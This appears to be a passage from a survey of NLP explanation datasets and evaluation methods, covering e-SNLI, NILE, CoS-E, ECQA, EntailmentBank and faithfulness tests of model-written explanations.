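Learning to explain barely affected label accuracy. Explaining before predicting the label lowered accuracy by about two points but produced much better explanations. The models also differed in other ways. Attention accounts for about half of the improvement in explanation scores from 34.68% to 64.27%. Camburu and colleagues also chose the explain-first models' settings by how well they predicted the wording of human explanations, but chose the label-first model's settings by label accuracy. Only about 80 explanations were graded per model, so each percentage has a standard error of about five points.

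BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts. When Camburu and colleagues compared the third human explanation of each sentence pair with the other two, BLEU was only 22.51. The predict-first model scored almost the same, although about two thirds of its graded explanations were wrong. The best model scored higher than the human explanations. "Not every patient is a man" and "The person on the table could be a woman" give the same reason in different words, but BLEU would penalise the difference. Camburu and colleagues therefore considered the score unreliable and relied on human judgement.

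This has made e-SNLI awkward to use as a benchmark. Abzianidze notes that later papers usually grade 50 to 100 explanations by hand, which is slow, unrepresentative and hard to replicate.

Training on the explanations also did little to help models with other data. Without further training, the predict-first model correctly labeled 57.16% of MNLI's more varied sentence pairs, compared with 57.00% for a model trained on labels alone. Only 1.92% of the explanations the predict-first model wrote for correctly labeled pairs were correct, and most were nonsense or off topic.

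### Predicting the label from the explanation alone

The explain-first design works because a separate network can predict the label from a human explanation 96.83% of the time, without seeing either sentence. Camburu and colleagues argue that when this design predicts the right label, people can have more trust that it does so for the right reasons. The prediction depends on the explanation because the network has no other information.

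But the network's prediction may depend on the explanation's form. An explanation that begins "Not every" probably belongs to a neutral pair, and one that includes "cannot" and "at the same time" to a contradiction. The network could get the label right without determining whether the two activities are incompatible. It would probably also label "A man cannot be in a park and outdoors at the same time" a contradiction, although the sentence is false.

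In *Make Up Your Mind!*, Camburu and colleagues list 28 templates that most explanations still follow after filtering. Each template belongs to one label. For example, "X is a type of Y" indicates entailment, "not all X are Y" a neutral pair, and "X is not the same as Y" a contradiction. They describe the templates as a natural consequence of the task and dataset, since they had not asked for any.

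Wiegreffe and Marasović agree that a template doesn't make an explanation bad. They recommend that researchers accept a structure if people naturally use it, and say so in the dataset's documentation. "Not every patient is a man" follows a template and gives the right reason. Templates are a problem for testing faithfulness because a model can use the template and ignore the rest of the explanation.

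Kumar and Talukdar (2020) show in *NILE* that this happens. They argue that the first network in the explain-first design has to infer the label before it can generate a suitable explanation, so the second network only has to identify which kind of explanation it received. In that case, the explanation justifies a decision the first network has already made.

Their own system, NILE, writes an explanation for each possible label. For the surgery pair, its three generators might write "A patient is a man", "Not every patient is a man" and "A patient is not a man". Another network reads the pair and the explanations and picks the label whose explanation fits best.

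To test whether NILE used the content of the explanations, Kumar and Talukdar replaced them with random explanations of the same kind from other pairs. The accuracy of an early version fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%. The network apparently used the form of each explanation to identify which label it was for, then classified the pair directly. Kumar and Talukdar then retrained it to score mismatched explanations lower than the right ones. The same replacement now lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%, which is about chance.

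They also tried an ERASER-style sufficiency test, giving the network the explanations without the pair. The early version was right 69.4% of the time and the retrained one 46.1%, so the early version looked more faithful even though it ignored the content. A test designed for this shortcut was more informative than erasing part of the input.

NILE could pass the shuffle test without using the reasoning in the explanations. For a pair about surgeons, a random explanation about dogs is easy to reject because the words don't match. A harder test would swap in a false explanation that uses the right words, such as "Every patient is a man." Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that the network could learn other shortcuts.

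NILE's explanations were no better than those of a simpler system that predicts the label first and then shows the matching explanation. Five judges marked an average of about 82 of NILE's first 100 test explanations as correct, compared with 81 for the simpler system and 71 for an updated explain-first model. NILE's main advantage is that researchers can change its explanations and see whether its predictions change.

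### Contradictory explanations

A model can also write two explanations that can't both be true. In one case from *Make Up Your Mind!*, the premise is about a man snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the explain-first model predicted entailment and wrote "Snowboarding is done outside." For "The guy is outside", it predicted contradiction and wrote "Snowboarding is not done outside."

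Camburu and colleagues searched for such cases automatically. They took an explanation the model had generated and turned it into an opposing statement by removing "not" or switching to another label's template. A second network, trained to generate a hypothesis from a premise and an explanation, then produced one that might lead the model to generate the opposing statement. They gave this hypothesis to the original model and checked whether it generated exactly that statement.

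A search starting from 9,824 test pairs found 1,044 contradictory pairs of explanations, of which 540 were distinct. In a sample of 100, 82% of the new hypotheses were realistic, which suggests about 443 genuine cases, or 4.5% of the test set. The true rate is probably higher, because the search counted only exact matches and tried few kinds of opposing statement.

A contradiction shows that there is a problem but does not identify it. The model may have reasoned badly about one of the pairs, or one of its explanations may not reflect how it reached its answer.

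Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, improved the search for contradictions by adding "not", replacing words with their opposites, and swapping in unrelated nouns. For WT5, a later model that writes explanations, the new search found contradictions for 12.88% of e-SNLI test pairs in 40 minutes, while the older search found them for 2.19% in ten days. For NILE, the new search found them for 3.13%.

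Jang and colleagues conclude that models with better explanations don't necessarily contradict themselves less. Their evidence comes from CoS-E, where people rated WT5's explanations above another model's even though WT5 contradicted itself more often. On e-SNLI, NILE had the higher ratings and fewer contradictions.

Giving the models relevant facts from a database, such as that a dirt bike is a motorcycle, left most of the contradictions in place. They fell from 12.88% to 11.45% for WT5 and from 3.13% to 2.42% for NILE.

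### From captions to photographs

SNLI's premises are captions, so researchers could replace each caption with its photograph and reuse the hypotheses, labels and explanations. Do, Camburu and colleagues (2020) built the e-SNLI-VE corpus this way, but first had to deal with many wrong labels.

A photograph usually contains more information than its caption. In one case, the caption says that a man and a woman are getting married, and the hypothesis places them inside a church. The label is neutral because the caption doesn't mention the location, but the photograph shows an outdoor wedding, so the label should be contradiction. Do and colleagues found that 30.6% of 150 neutral labels were wrong when checked against the photographs.

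Researchers collected new labels and explanations for the neutral pairs in the validation and test sets. Only about 62% of these pairs stayed neutral, and the error rate in a sample fell to about 12%. Some of the remaining errors are hard to avoid because the task is ambiguous. When three of the researchers independently labeled 100 examples, all three agreed on only 54.

The old explanations also fitted the photographs badly. Even among correctly labeled examples, only 57% were relevant, compared with 83.5% of the newly written explanations. For example, "Cooking in his apartment is cooking" tells a person looking at the photograph very little, though it makes sense to someone comparing a caption with a hypothesis.

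Do and colleagues left the training set unchanged, but *e-ViL* (2021) cleaned it automatically, using the five captions that come with each photograph. A filter removed a neutral example if a language inference model predicted from these captions, with high confidence, that the label was wrong. In a sample of 535 examples, this filter lowered the error rate for neutral labels from 39% to 24%. Other filters removed explanations with words such as "synonym" or "sentence", which usually refer to the missing caption.

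The revised corpus has about 431,000 examples. Annotators judged that 82.8% of its explanations justified the answer at least weakly, compared with 91.4% and 87.9% for two other datasets with explanations for images. Wiegreffe and Marasović consider e-SNLI-VE an example of the trade-off between cost and quality, and recommend having people edit automatically assembled explanations. Human editing seems especially important here because many of the errors can be found only by looking at the photograph.

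### Recent work with language models

Researchers still use e-SNLI, now often with large language models. *LiTEx* tested whether highlights help these models write explanations similar to those people write. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3 and Llama 3.3 were given a sentence pair and its label, and wrote several explanations under different instructions.

Asking the models to choose highlights first didn't improve their explanations. On a measure of similarity in meaning to the human explanations, GPT-4o scored 0.554 with highlights and 0.556 without, while Llama's score fell from 0.466 to 0.367. Describing the eight types of reasoning to the models raised the scores to as much as 0.608 and 0.609, but the comparison isn't entirely even because the models also received an example of each type. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) applies *LiTEx*'s categories to two other inference datasets in which annotators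 disagree about the label itself.

Other projects use the corpus to test faithfulness. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) uses it as one of three datasets to study explanations from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models after compression, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trained two smaller models, T5 and BART, to write explanations using highlighted words or interactions between words. Over five training runs, these models wrote significantly fewer unfaithful explanations than ordinarily trained versions did. Highlights may therefore help guide a written explanation even where they can't replace it.

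*ICE* (2026) compared plausibility and faithfulness on e-SNLI for GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral. For all three models, the correlation between agreement with human highlights and faithfulness was below 0.04 in absolute value, so choosing the explanations that looked most human would not have produced more faithful ones. The restricted highlights for neutral pairs may partly explain the weak correlation.

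## Explanation datasets beyond highlights

e-SNLI appears twice in the review of 65 datasets by Wiegreffe and Marasović, once for its highlights and once for its written explanations. The review sorts datasets into highlights, free-text explanations and structured explanations, with 24, 27 and 14 entries. Both releases of CoS-E also appear under two types, so the number of separate collections is slightly below 65.

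### One question explained in three ways

Suppose a model has to answer the question "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" from this invented passage:

> Aristotle died in 322 BC. He had founded a school in Athens. The first laptops appeared in the early 1980s.

| Type | Explanation for the answer "no" |
|---|---|
| Highlights | "Aristotle died in 322 BC" and "The first laptops appeared in the early 1980s" |
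| Free text | Nobody can use a machine that was invented long after their death. |
| Structured | 1. When did Aristotle die? 322 BC. 2. When did laptops appear? The early 1980s. 3. Is the date in step 2 before the date in step 1? No. |

Only the highlights point to exact places in the input. Researchers can compare them with another person's highlights, or delete the highlighted words and run the model again. But highlights can contain only text from the passage, so they leave out the rule that connects the two dates.

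Free text can state that rule, express doubt, or explain why another answer is wrong. But it doesn't have to show where the facts came from or how they fit together.

The structured explanation makes these connections explicit, since step 3 compares the results of steps 1 and 2. A careful writer could describe the same steps in free text, but a program couldn't reliably find them there. However, each structured form suits only some questions. For example, steps for comparing dates don't help explain why a joke is offensive.

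### CoS-E and its successor

To build CoS-E, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) showed crowd workers a question with its correct answer and asked why that answer was the most appropriate (*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*). Each question was explained by one worker. The web form required at least four words and rejected text copied from the question or the answer choices. They also replaced explanations that merely called the answer correct or obvious, but they acknowledge that many of the remaining ones were noisy.

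In the later release, Wiegreffe and Marasović found the explanation "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" attached to 529 different questions. They suspect that a single annotator pasted it in. Another 134 questions have the explanation "health complications", and 522 have some version of "this word is the most relevant". Together these make up about 11% of the 10,962 explanations. The sentence about rivers has four words, just enough to pass the length check. "Health complications" has only two and should have failed, which suggests that the check didn't always work.

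Rajani and colleagues tested how much the explanations helped a BERT classifier on 950 validation questions with three choices each:

| Added to the question | When the classifier received it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 63.8% |
| Human free text | training only | 65.5% |
| Free text from a language model | training and testing | 72.6% |
| Human highlights | training and testing | 70.0% |
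| Human free text | training and testing | 89.8% |

The last result is weaker evidence for free text over highlights than it looks, because the workers knew the right answer when they wrote, and 58% of their explanations contain it. A classifier given the human explanation and the choices, but not the question, was still right 84.5% of the time.

The 72.6% figure is more meaningful because the language model generated its explanations without being given the answer. Explaining first raised accuracy by almost nine points here, but lowered it by about two on e-SNLI. Perhaps common-sense questions benefit more from the knowledge a language model can add.

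*Explanations for CommonsenseQA* (Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues, 2021) introduced ECQA, a set of new explanations for the same 10,962 questions. One question asks where a frisbee in play is likely to be, and the choices are outside, park, roof, tree and air. CoS-E's explanation is "A frisbee floats on air." ECQA's explanation is that a frisbee is a disc designed to skim through the air, and that it can be outside or in a park at any time but on a roof or in a tree only after play. This is an improvement because "outside" is also true of a frisbee in play, so the reader needs to know why "air" is better.

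Annotators at a private firm first listed facts that supported the right answer (about two per question on average) and facts that ruled out the others (about four). They then combined the facts for each question into a paragraph, with an average length of 49.5 words, compared with 6.8 for CoS-E.

Three judges compared the two datasets on 100 questions. On average, they preferred ECQA's explanation 92.3% of the time and CoS-E's 0.3%, and they considered both bad in most of the remaining cases. The comparison was effectively not blind, because ECQA's 50-word paragraphs are easy to tell from CoS-E's seven-word sentences. When judges rated ECQA by itself, 83% of samples got full marks for the supporting facts, but only 67% did for the facts against the wrong choices.

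Wiegreffe and Marasović say they know of no dataset with contrastive free text, meaning written explanations of why one answer is right instead of another. ECQA, a dataset they list, seems to come close.

### Fact-checking, social bias and images

Some free-text datasets reuse existing explanations. LIAR-PLUS uses the conclusions of published fact-checks as explanations for 12,836 claims, and PUBHEALTH has 11,832 automatically collected explanations for health claims. Reusing explanations saves annotation work, but fact-checkers write for readers who want a verdict, and they may cite evidence that the model never receives.

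SBIC, a dataset on social bias, has explanations for almost 49,000 examples. One post reads "We shouldn't lower our standards just to hire more women", and the explanation is that the post implies women are less qualified. The post doesn't state this, so highlighting its words couldn't express it. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that 82% of SBIC's annotators described themselves as white. This matters because, according to evidence they cite, annotators often judge African-American English to be disproportionately offensive.

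For image datasets, Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend the quality control used for VCR, which has about 290,000 examples. Workers had to pass an exam before writing questions, answers and explanations about pictures. The lead author reviewed their work every 48 hours, and trusted workers rated about one task in 50. Almost every explanation in VCR is unique. VQA-E has about 270,000 explanations generated automatically from image captions, and a later study found them notably less plausible than VCR's.

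### Structured explanations and how to score them

BLEU, the word-overlap score from machine translation, was unreliable for e-SNLI's written explanations. Abzianidze argues that translation scores fail here because explanations of an inference problem can vary in wording much more than translations of a source text. Structured explanations are easier to score because a program can compare their parts, such as the facts they use or the phrases they link.

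*WorldTree* (Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues, 2018) explains 1,680 elementary science questions with facts from a set of tables. One question asks what happens as the kinetic energy of water molecules increases, and the answer is that liquid water becomes water vapour. The explanation includes a central fact about boiling, the linking fact "Water is a kind of liquid", and "To add means to increase", which only connects the wording of other facts. Every fact must share a word with the question, the answer or another fact, and these shared words link the facts into a graph. The average explanation has 6.3 facts. The second version has 4,376 questions and about 9,000 facts to choose from, according to *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (2021).

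Each fact is a numbered table row, so a program can check whether a system found the right rows. *Red Dragon AI at TextGraphs 2019 Shared Task* (2019) describes a competition based on this task. The weakness is that a question can have several correct explanations. Jansen and colleagues give this as one reason why agreement between annotators is hard to measure, and they relied on four rounds of review instead. The graph also links facts by shared words, so it doesn't show which fact follows from which.

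*R4C* (Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui, 2019) breaks explanations into units smaller than a sentence. It builds on HotpotQA, a dataset in which people had marked the sentences that support each answer. One marked sentence states both that *Return to Olympus* is an album by Malfunkshun and that Malfunkshun is a rock band, but only the second fact matters for the question. Inoue and colleagues therefore had crowd workers write each step of an explanation as two entities and a relation, such as "Malfunkshun / is / a rock band". They collected three explanations for each of 4,588 questions.

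A program scores a model's explanation by pairing each of the explanation's steps with at most one reference step, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. Suppose a model gives three steps, the reference has five, and the paired steps have similarities of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.8. The total is 1.9, so precision is 1.9/3 = 0.63, recall is 1.9/5 = 0.38 and F1 is 0.475.

Similarity here depends on how many characters must change to turn one phrase into the other, which is a poor guide to meaning. If the program divides the number of changes by the length of the longer phrase and subtracts the result from 1, "is in" and "is located in" have a similarity of 0.38, while "is a member of" and "is not a member of" have 0.78.

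Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *QED*, break the link between a question and its answer into three parts. For the question of how many seats the University of Michigan's stadium has, these are:

- the sentence with the answer, "Its official capacity is 107,601"
- the phrases that refer to the same thing, "Its" and "university of michigan stadium"
- the inference from "X's official capacity is ANSWER" to the number of seats in X

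A program can check the sentence and the linked phrases directly. Lamm and colleagues measured agreement between annotators this way, with an F1 of 88.4 for finding the phrases and 84.1 for linking them. But QED doesn't explain the inference from capacity to seats. The format also failed for 23% of the questions with a valid short answer, typically because the answer depended on several sentences. Still, in a large user study, QED explanations helped untrained people spot a model's errors.

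The laptop question comes from StrategyQA, which *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021) introduced. Its questions don't reveal the steps needed to answer them, so annotators wrote out the steps and attached Wikipedia evidence to each. *Rethinking with Retrieval* (2023) gives averages of 2.9 steps and 2.3 evidence paragraphs per question. Every answer is yes or no, so guessing would be right about half the time, and the evidence is a stricter test. A program can check whether a system found the right paragraphs, but the steps are ordinary sentences, so scoring them again raises the problem of comparing wording.

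### Proof-like trees

Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues created EntailmentBank in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021) because highlights show the evidence for an answer but rarely the reasoning that leads to it. EntailmentBank shows how each conclusion follows from earlier ones. For example, a mirror is a reflective object, and reflective objects reflect light, so a mirror reflects light. That conclusion can then serve as a premise for the next step, until the tree reaches a statement that combines the question and its answer.

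The 1,840 trees average 7.6 sentences and 3.2 steps. Each took about 20 minutes to build, and the whole dataset took about 600 paid hours.

Dalvi and colleagues score the starting facts, the steps and the intermediate conclusions separately. A step counts as correct if it combines exactly the same sentences as the reference step. They use a trained model to measure whether the wording of an intermediate conclusion is similar enough. A tree is perfect only if all three parts match. The table gives the results for their fine-tuned language model, T5.

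| Facts given to the model | Starting facts, F1 | Steps, F1 | Intermediate conclusions, F1 | Perfect trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the right ones | 99.0 | 51.5 | 71.2 | 35.3% |
| The right ones among 30 sentences | 89.1 | 41.4 | 66.2 | 25.6% |
| 25 retrieved from the full collection | 39.9 | 7.4 | 35.9 | 2.9% |

Separate scores help locate the problem. In the last row, the search step found only 66.1% of the needed facts on average, which meant many trees were bound to fail before the model began reasoning.

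The automatic scores are too low, though. If the reference combines three facts in one step and the model combines two of them first and then adds the third, the model scores 100 for its starting facts and 0 for its steps. When people checked 50 trees built from only the right facts, they accepted 58%, compared with 35% under automatic scoring.

Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner*, searched for facts and built the tree one step at a time. They reported a gain of around 300% in overall correctness. If this refers to the full collection, the share of perfect trees would have risen from 2.9% to about 12%.

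Abzianidze objects that EntailmentBank covers only entailment, and that each step is a small, unexplained inference problem. He also says that tree matching penalises any paraphrase of an intermediate conclusion. That seems too strong, since the similarity model accepts some paraphrases, but a valid tree with a different shape loses points. He proposes generating structured explanations with an automated theorem prover, which he estimates could produce at least 20,000 proofs from existing inference datasets.

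### Advice on collecting explanations

Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend running a pilot study before collecting free-text explanations. If people naturally explain a task with a regular structure, as they did for e-SNLI, researchers can design the annotation form around it. Otherwise, they know they will need other kinds of quality control.

They also recommend collecting explanations in two stages, with one group of people or a program writing drafts and another group editing them. If the second group only judges the drafts, it can remove bad explanations but not repair them. Editing also reduces the influence of any one writer's habits. The evidence comes from outside explanation research. When workers edited hypotheses for part of the MNLI inference dataset instead of writing them from scratch, the results contained fewer accidental clues to the label. An editor may still keep the draft's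 reasoning, so edited explanations probably show less of the variation in how people would explain the same answer.

R4C supports the advice to collect several explanations per example. Qualified workers wrote new explanations for 100 questions, which were scored like a model's output. The average F1 was 69.0 with one reference per question and 75.6 with three, when only the closest reference counted. For relations alone, where wording varies most, it rose from 55.5 to 70.0. With a single reference, people therefore lost points for explanations that were closer to another worker's.

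Using many annotators and limiting how much each one writes keeps models from learning one person's habits. It would also have limited the damage from the sentence about rivers. But ECQA assigned all the questions about a concept to one annotator, to speed up the work and avoid contradictory facts. That is a reasonable trade-off if other people check the results, although it ties each topic to one person's way of explaining.

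Wiegreffe and Marasović want researchers to publish their annotation instructions word for word or show the annotation form. Otherwise, readers may mistake a practical rule for a requirement of all good explanations. For example, e-SNLI's explanations had to make sense without the sentence pair, but a good explanation doesn't have to meet that condition.

They also suggest asking annotators whether they agree with the label they are explaining, because someone who disagrees can only guess at the reasons for it. Ideally, the same person would choose the label and explain it.

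### Testing free text without erasing words

ERASER's faithfulness scores don't apply to free-text explanations, because these may use words that aren't in the input and so can't be deleted from it. If the model writes its explanation after answering, deleting the explanation can't change the answer either.

The objection is weaker when the model explains first, because it then reads the explanation before answering. Researchers can replace the explanation and see whether the answer changes, as in the NILE experiments on e-SNLI. This test shows whether the answer depends on the text of the explanation, but not whether the explanation gives all the reasons for the answer.

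A model's answer doesn't always follow from its explanation. In *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026), a language model concluded in its written reasoning that the answer was A, then chose a different one. The researchers also checked the Qwen3-8B model's reasoning on 1,319 school maths problems. They judged the reasoning correct on 1,201 problems, but the final answer was wrong on 33 of those. Making the model rely more on its written reasoning fixed ten of the 33 without making any correct answers wrong.

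*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) surveys tests that work whether the explanation comes before or after the answer. In a counterfactual test, researchers insert something into the input that changes the model's answer. If adding the word "village" turns a positive prediction negative but the explanation mentions only the pacing, it has left out the word that changed the prediction.

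A reconstruction test builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checks whether the model gives the same answer. A simulatability test measures whether someone who has read the explanation can predict the model's answers to similar inputs. Patil also cites the objection that many such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how it reached its answer.

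His own test uses simple classifiers that give each word a weight. For each text, he lists the words that count for and against an answer, then checks which of them appear in the explanation by DeepSeek-R1, a large language model. On film reviews, news articles and short descriptions, explanations of correct answers mentioned more supporting words and fewer opposing ones than explanations of wrong answers did.

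The method may partly explain this pattern. Patil describes counting words as supporting if they favour the simple classifier's answer. If DeepSeek-R1 gives a different answer and accurately identifies the words that led to it, the test would count those words as opposing evidence.

### Explanations written by language models

People wrote or marked the explanations in more than 90% of the datasets in the 2021 review. Language models can now write explanations far more cheaply, and researchers often use these explanations to train smaller models. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) use "rationales" to mean free-text reasoning and test whether training on it helps. They had GPT-3.5 write explanations for 20,000 training examples in each of 18 tasks, then trained one copy of Llama-2-7B on the answers alone and another on the explanations followed by the answers.

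Accuracy rose by more than 40 points on all four maths datasets but fell on 11 of the 18 tasks. Explanations from the stronger models Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini also lowered accuracy on some tasks, so weak explanation-writing models don't fully explain the losses. Zhu and colleagues think task difficulty determines whether explanations help. By their fitted line, explanations help when a model trained on answers alone has an accuracy below about 84%, assuming that a plus sign in the printed formula should be a minus.

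The quality of the explanations could also differ between tasks. Zhu and colleagues kept an explanation only if GPT-3.5 then reached the right answer. This filter works well for maths. In the 2026 experiment, Qwen3-8B's reasoning was faulty on only eight of the 1,176 problems it solved. But faulty reasoning can easily lead to the right answer on a yes/no question, so the filter would let more of it through on such tasks. Zhu and colleagues did briefly check the quality and were satisfied.

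Language models now also do some of the grading. In *RuleTrek* (2026), a benchmark for applying rules to complex scenarios, a model gives each written derivation marks from 0 to 100 for the facts used, the rules applied, the calculations and the overall support. This avoids EntailmentBank's problem with valid trees that differ in shape from the reference tree. But the judge is told to use "holistic judgment, without fixed formulas", which brings back some of the subjectivity that structured explanations were meant to reduce. Ordinary code checks the final answers separately.

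### Quoted evidence and other languages

A model can also quote words as the basis for its answer and then explain them in free text. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied deletion tests to such quotes in *Lost in Interpretation*. They machine-translated e-SNLI, FEVER and HateXplain from English into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, and asked two language models to explain their answers either in the language of the text or in English. The quotes were always in the language of the text.

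Their comprehensiveness score is the share of answers that change when the quoted words are masked, and their sufficiency score is the share that stay the same when only those words remain. Higher is better for both. On Hindi e-SNLI, asking the Qwen2.5-7B model to explain in English instead of Hindi lowered comprehensiveness from 0.719 to 0.461 but raised sufficiency from 0.253 to 0.387. Across all tests, the choice of language changed accuracy by no more than 0.01.

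Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the quotes had become neat summaries that mattered less to the prediction. The fall in comprehensiveness supports this, but the rise in sufficiency would normally be a good sign. The model may instead have chosen quotes that were sufficient by themselves while the rest of the text contained equally good evidence. Either way, the scores evaluate only the quotes, and the free text beside them could still be misleading.

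The quotes often agreed better with human evidence when the explanations were in English. Agreement rose from 0.375 to 0.507 for Qwen on Bengali e-SNLI, though it fell from 0.597 to 0.516 on Chinese. These figures are less reliable than the deletion results because Banerjee and colleagues found the human evidence in e-SNLI by translating the written explanations and looking for exact matches in the translated sentences, so a translator's choice of synonym could remove a match.

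Translation lets researchers compare languages on the same examples, but it doesn't show how Hindi or Arabic speakers would explain an answer themselves. The problem is greatest for HateXplain, where an insult may depend on slang. Asking for English explanations on that dataset lowered both faithfulness and agreement with human evidence, which Banerjee and colleagues attribute to lost social cues. Some of those cues may already have been lost when the posts were translated from English.
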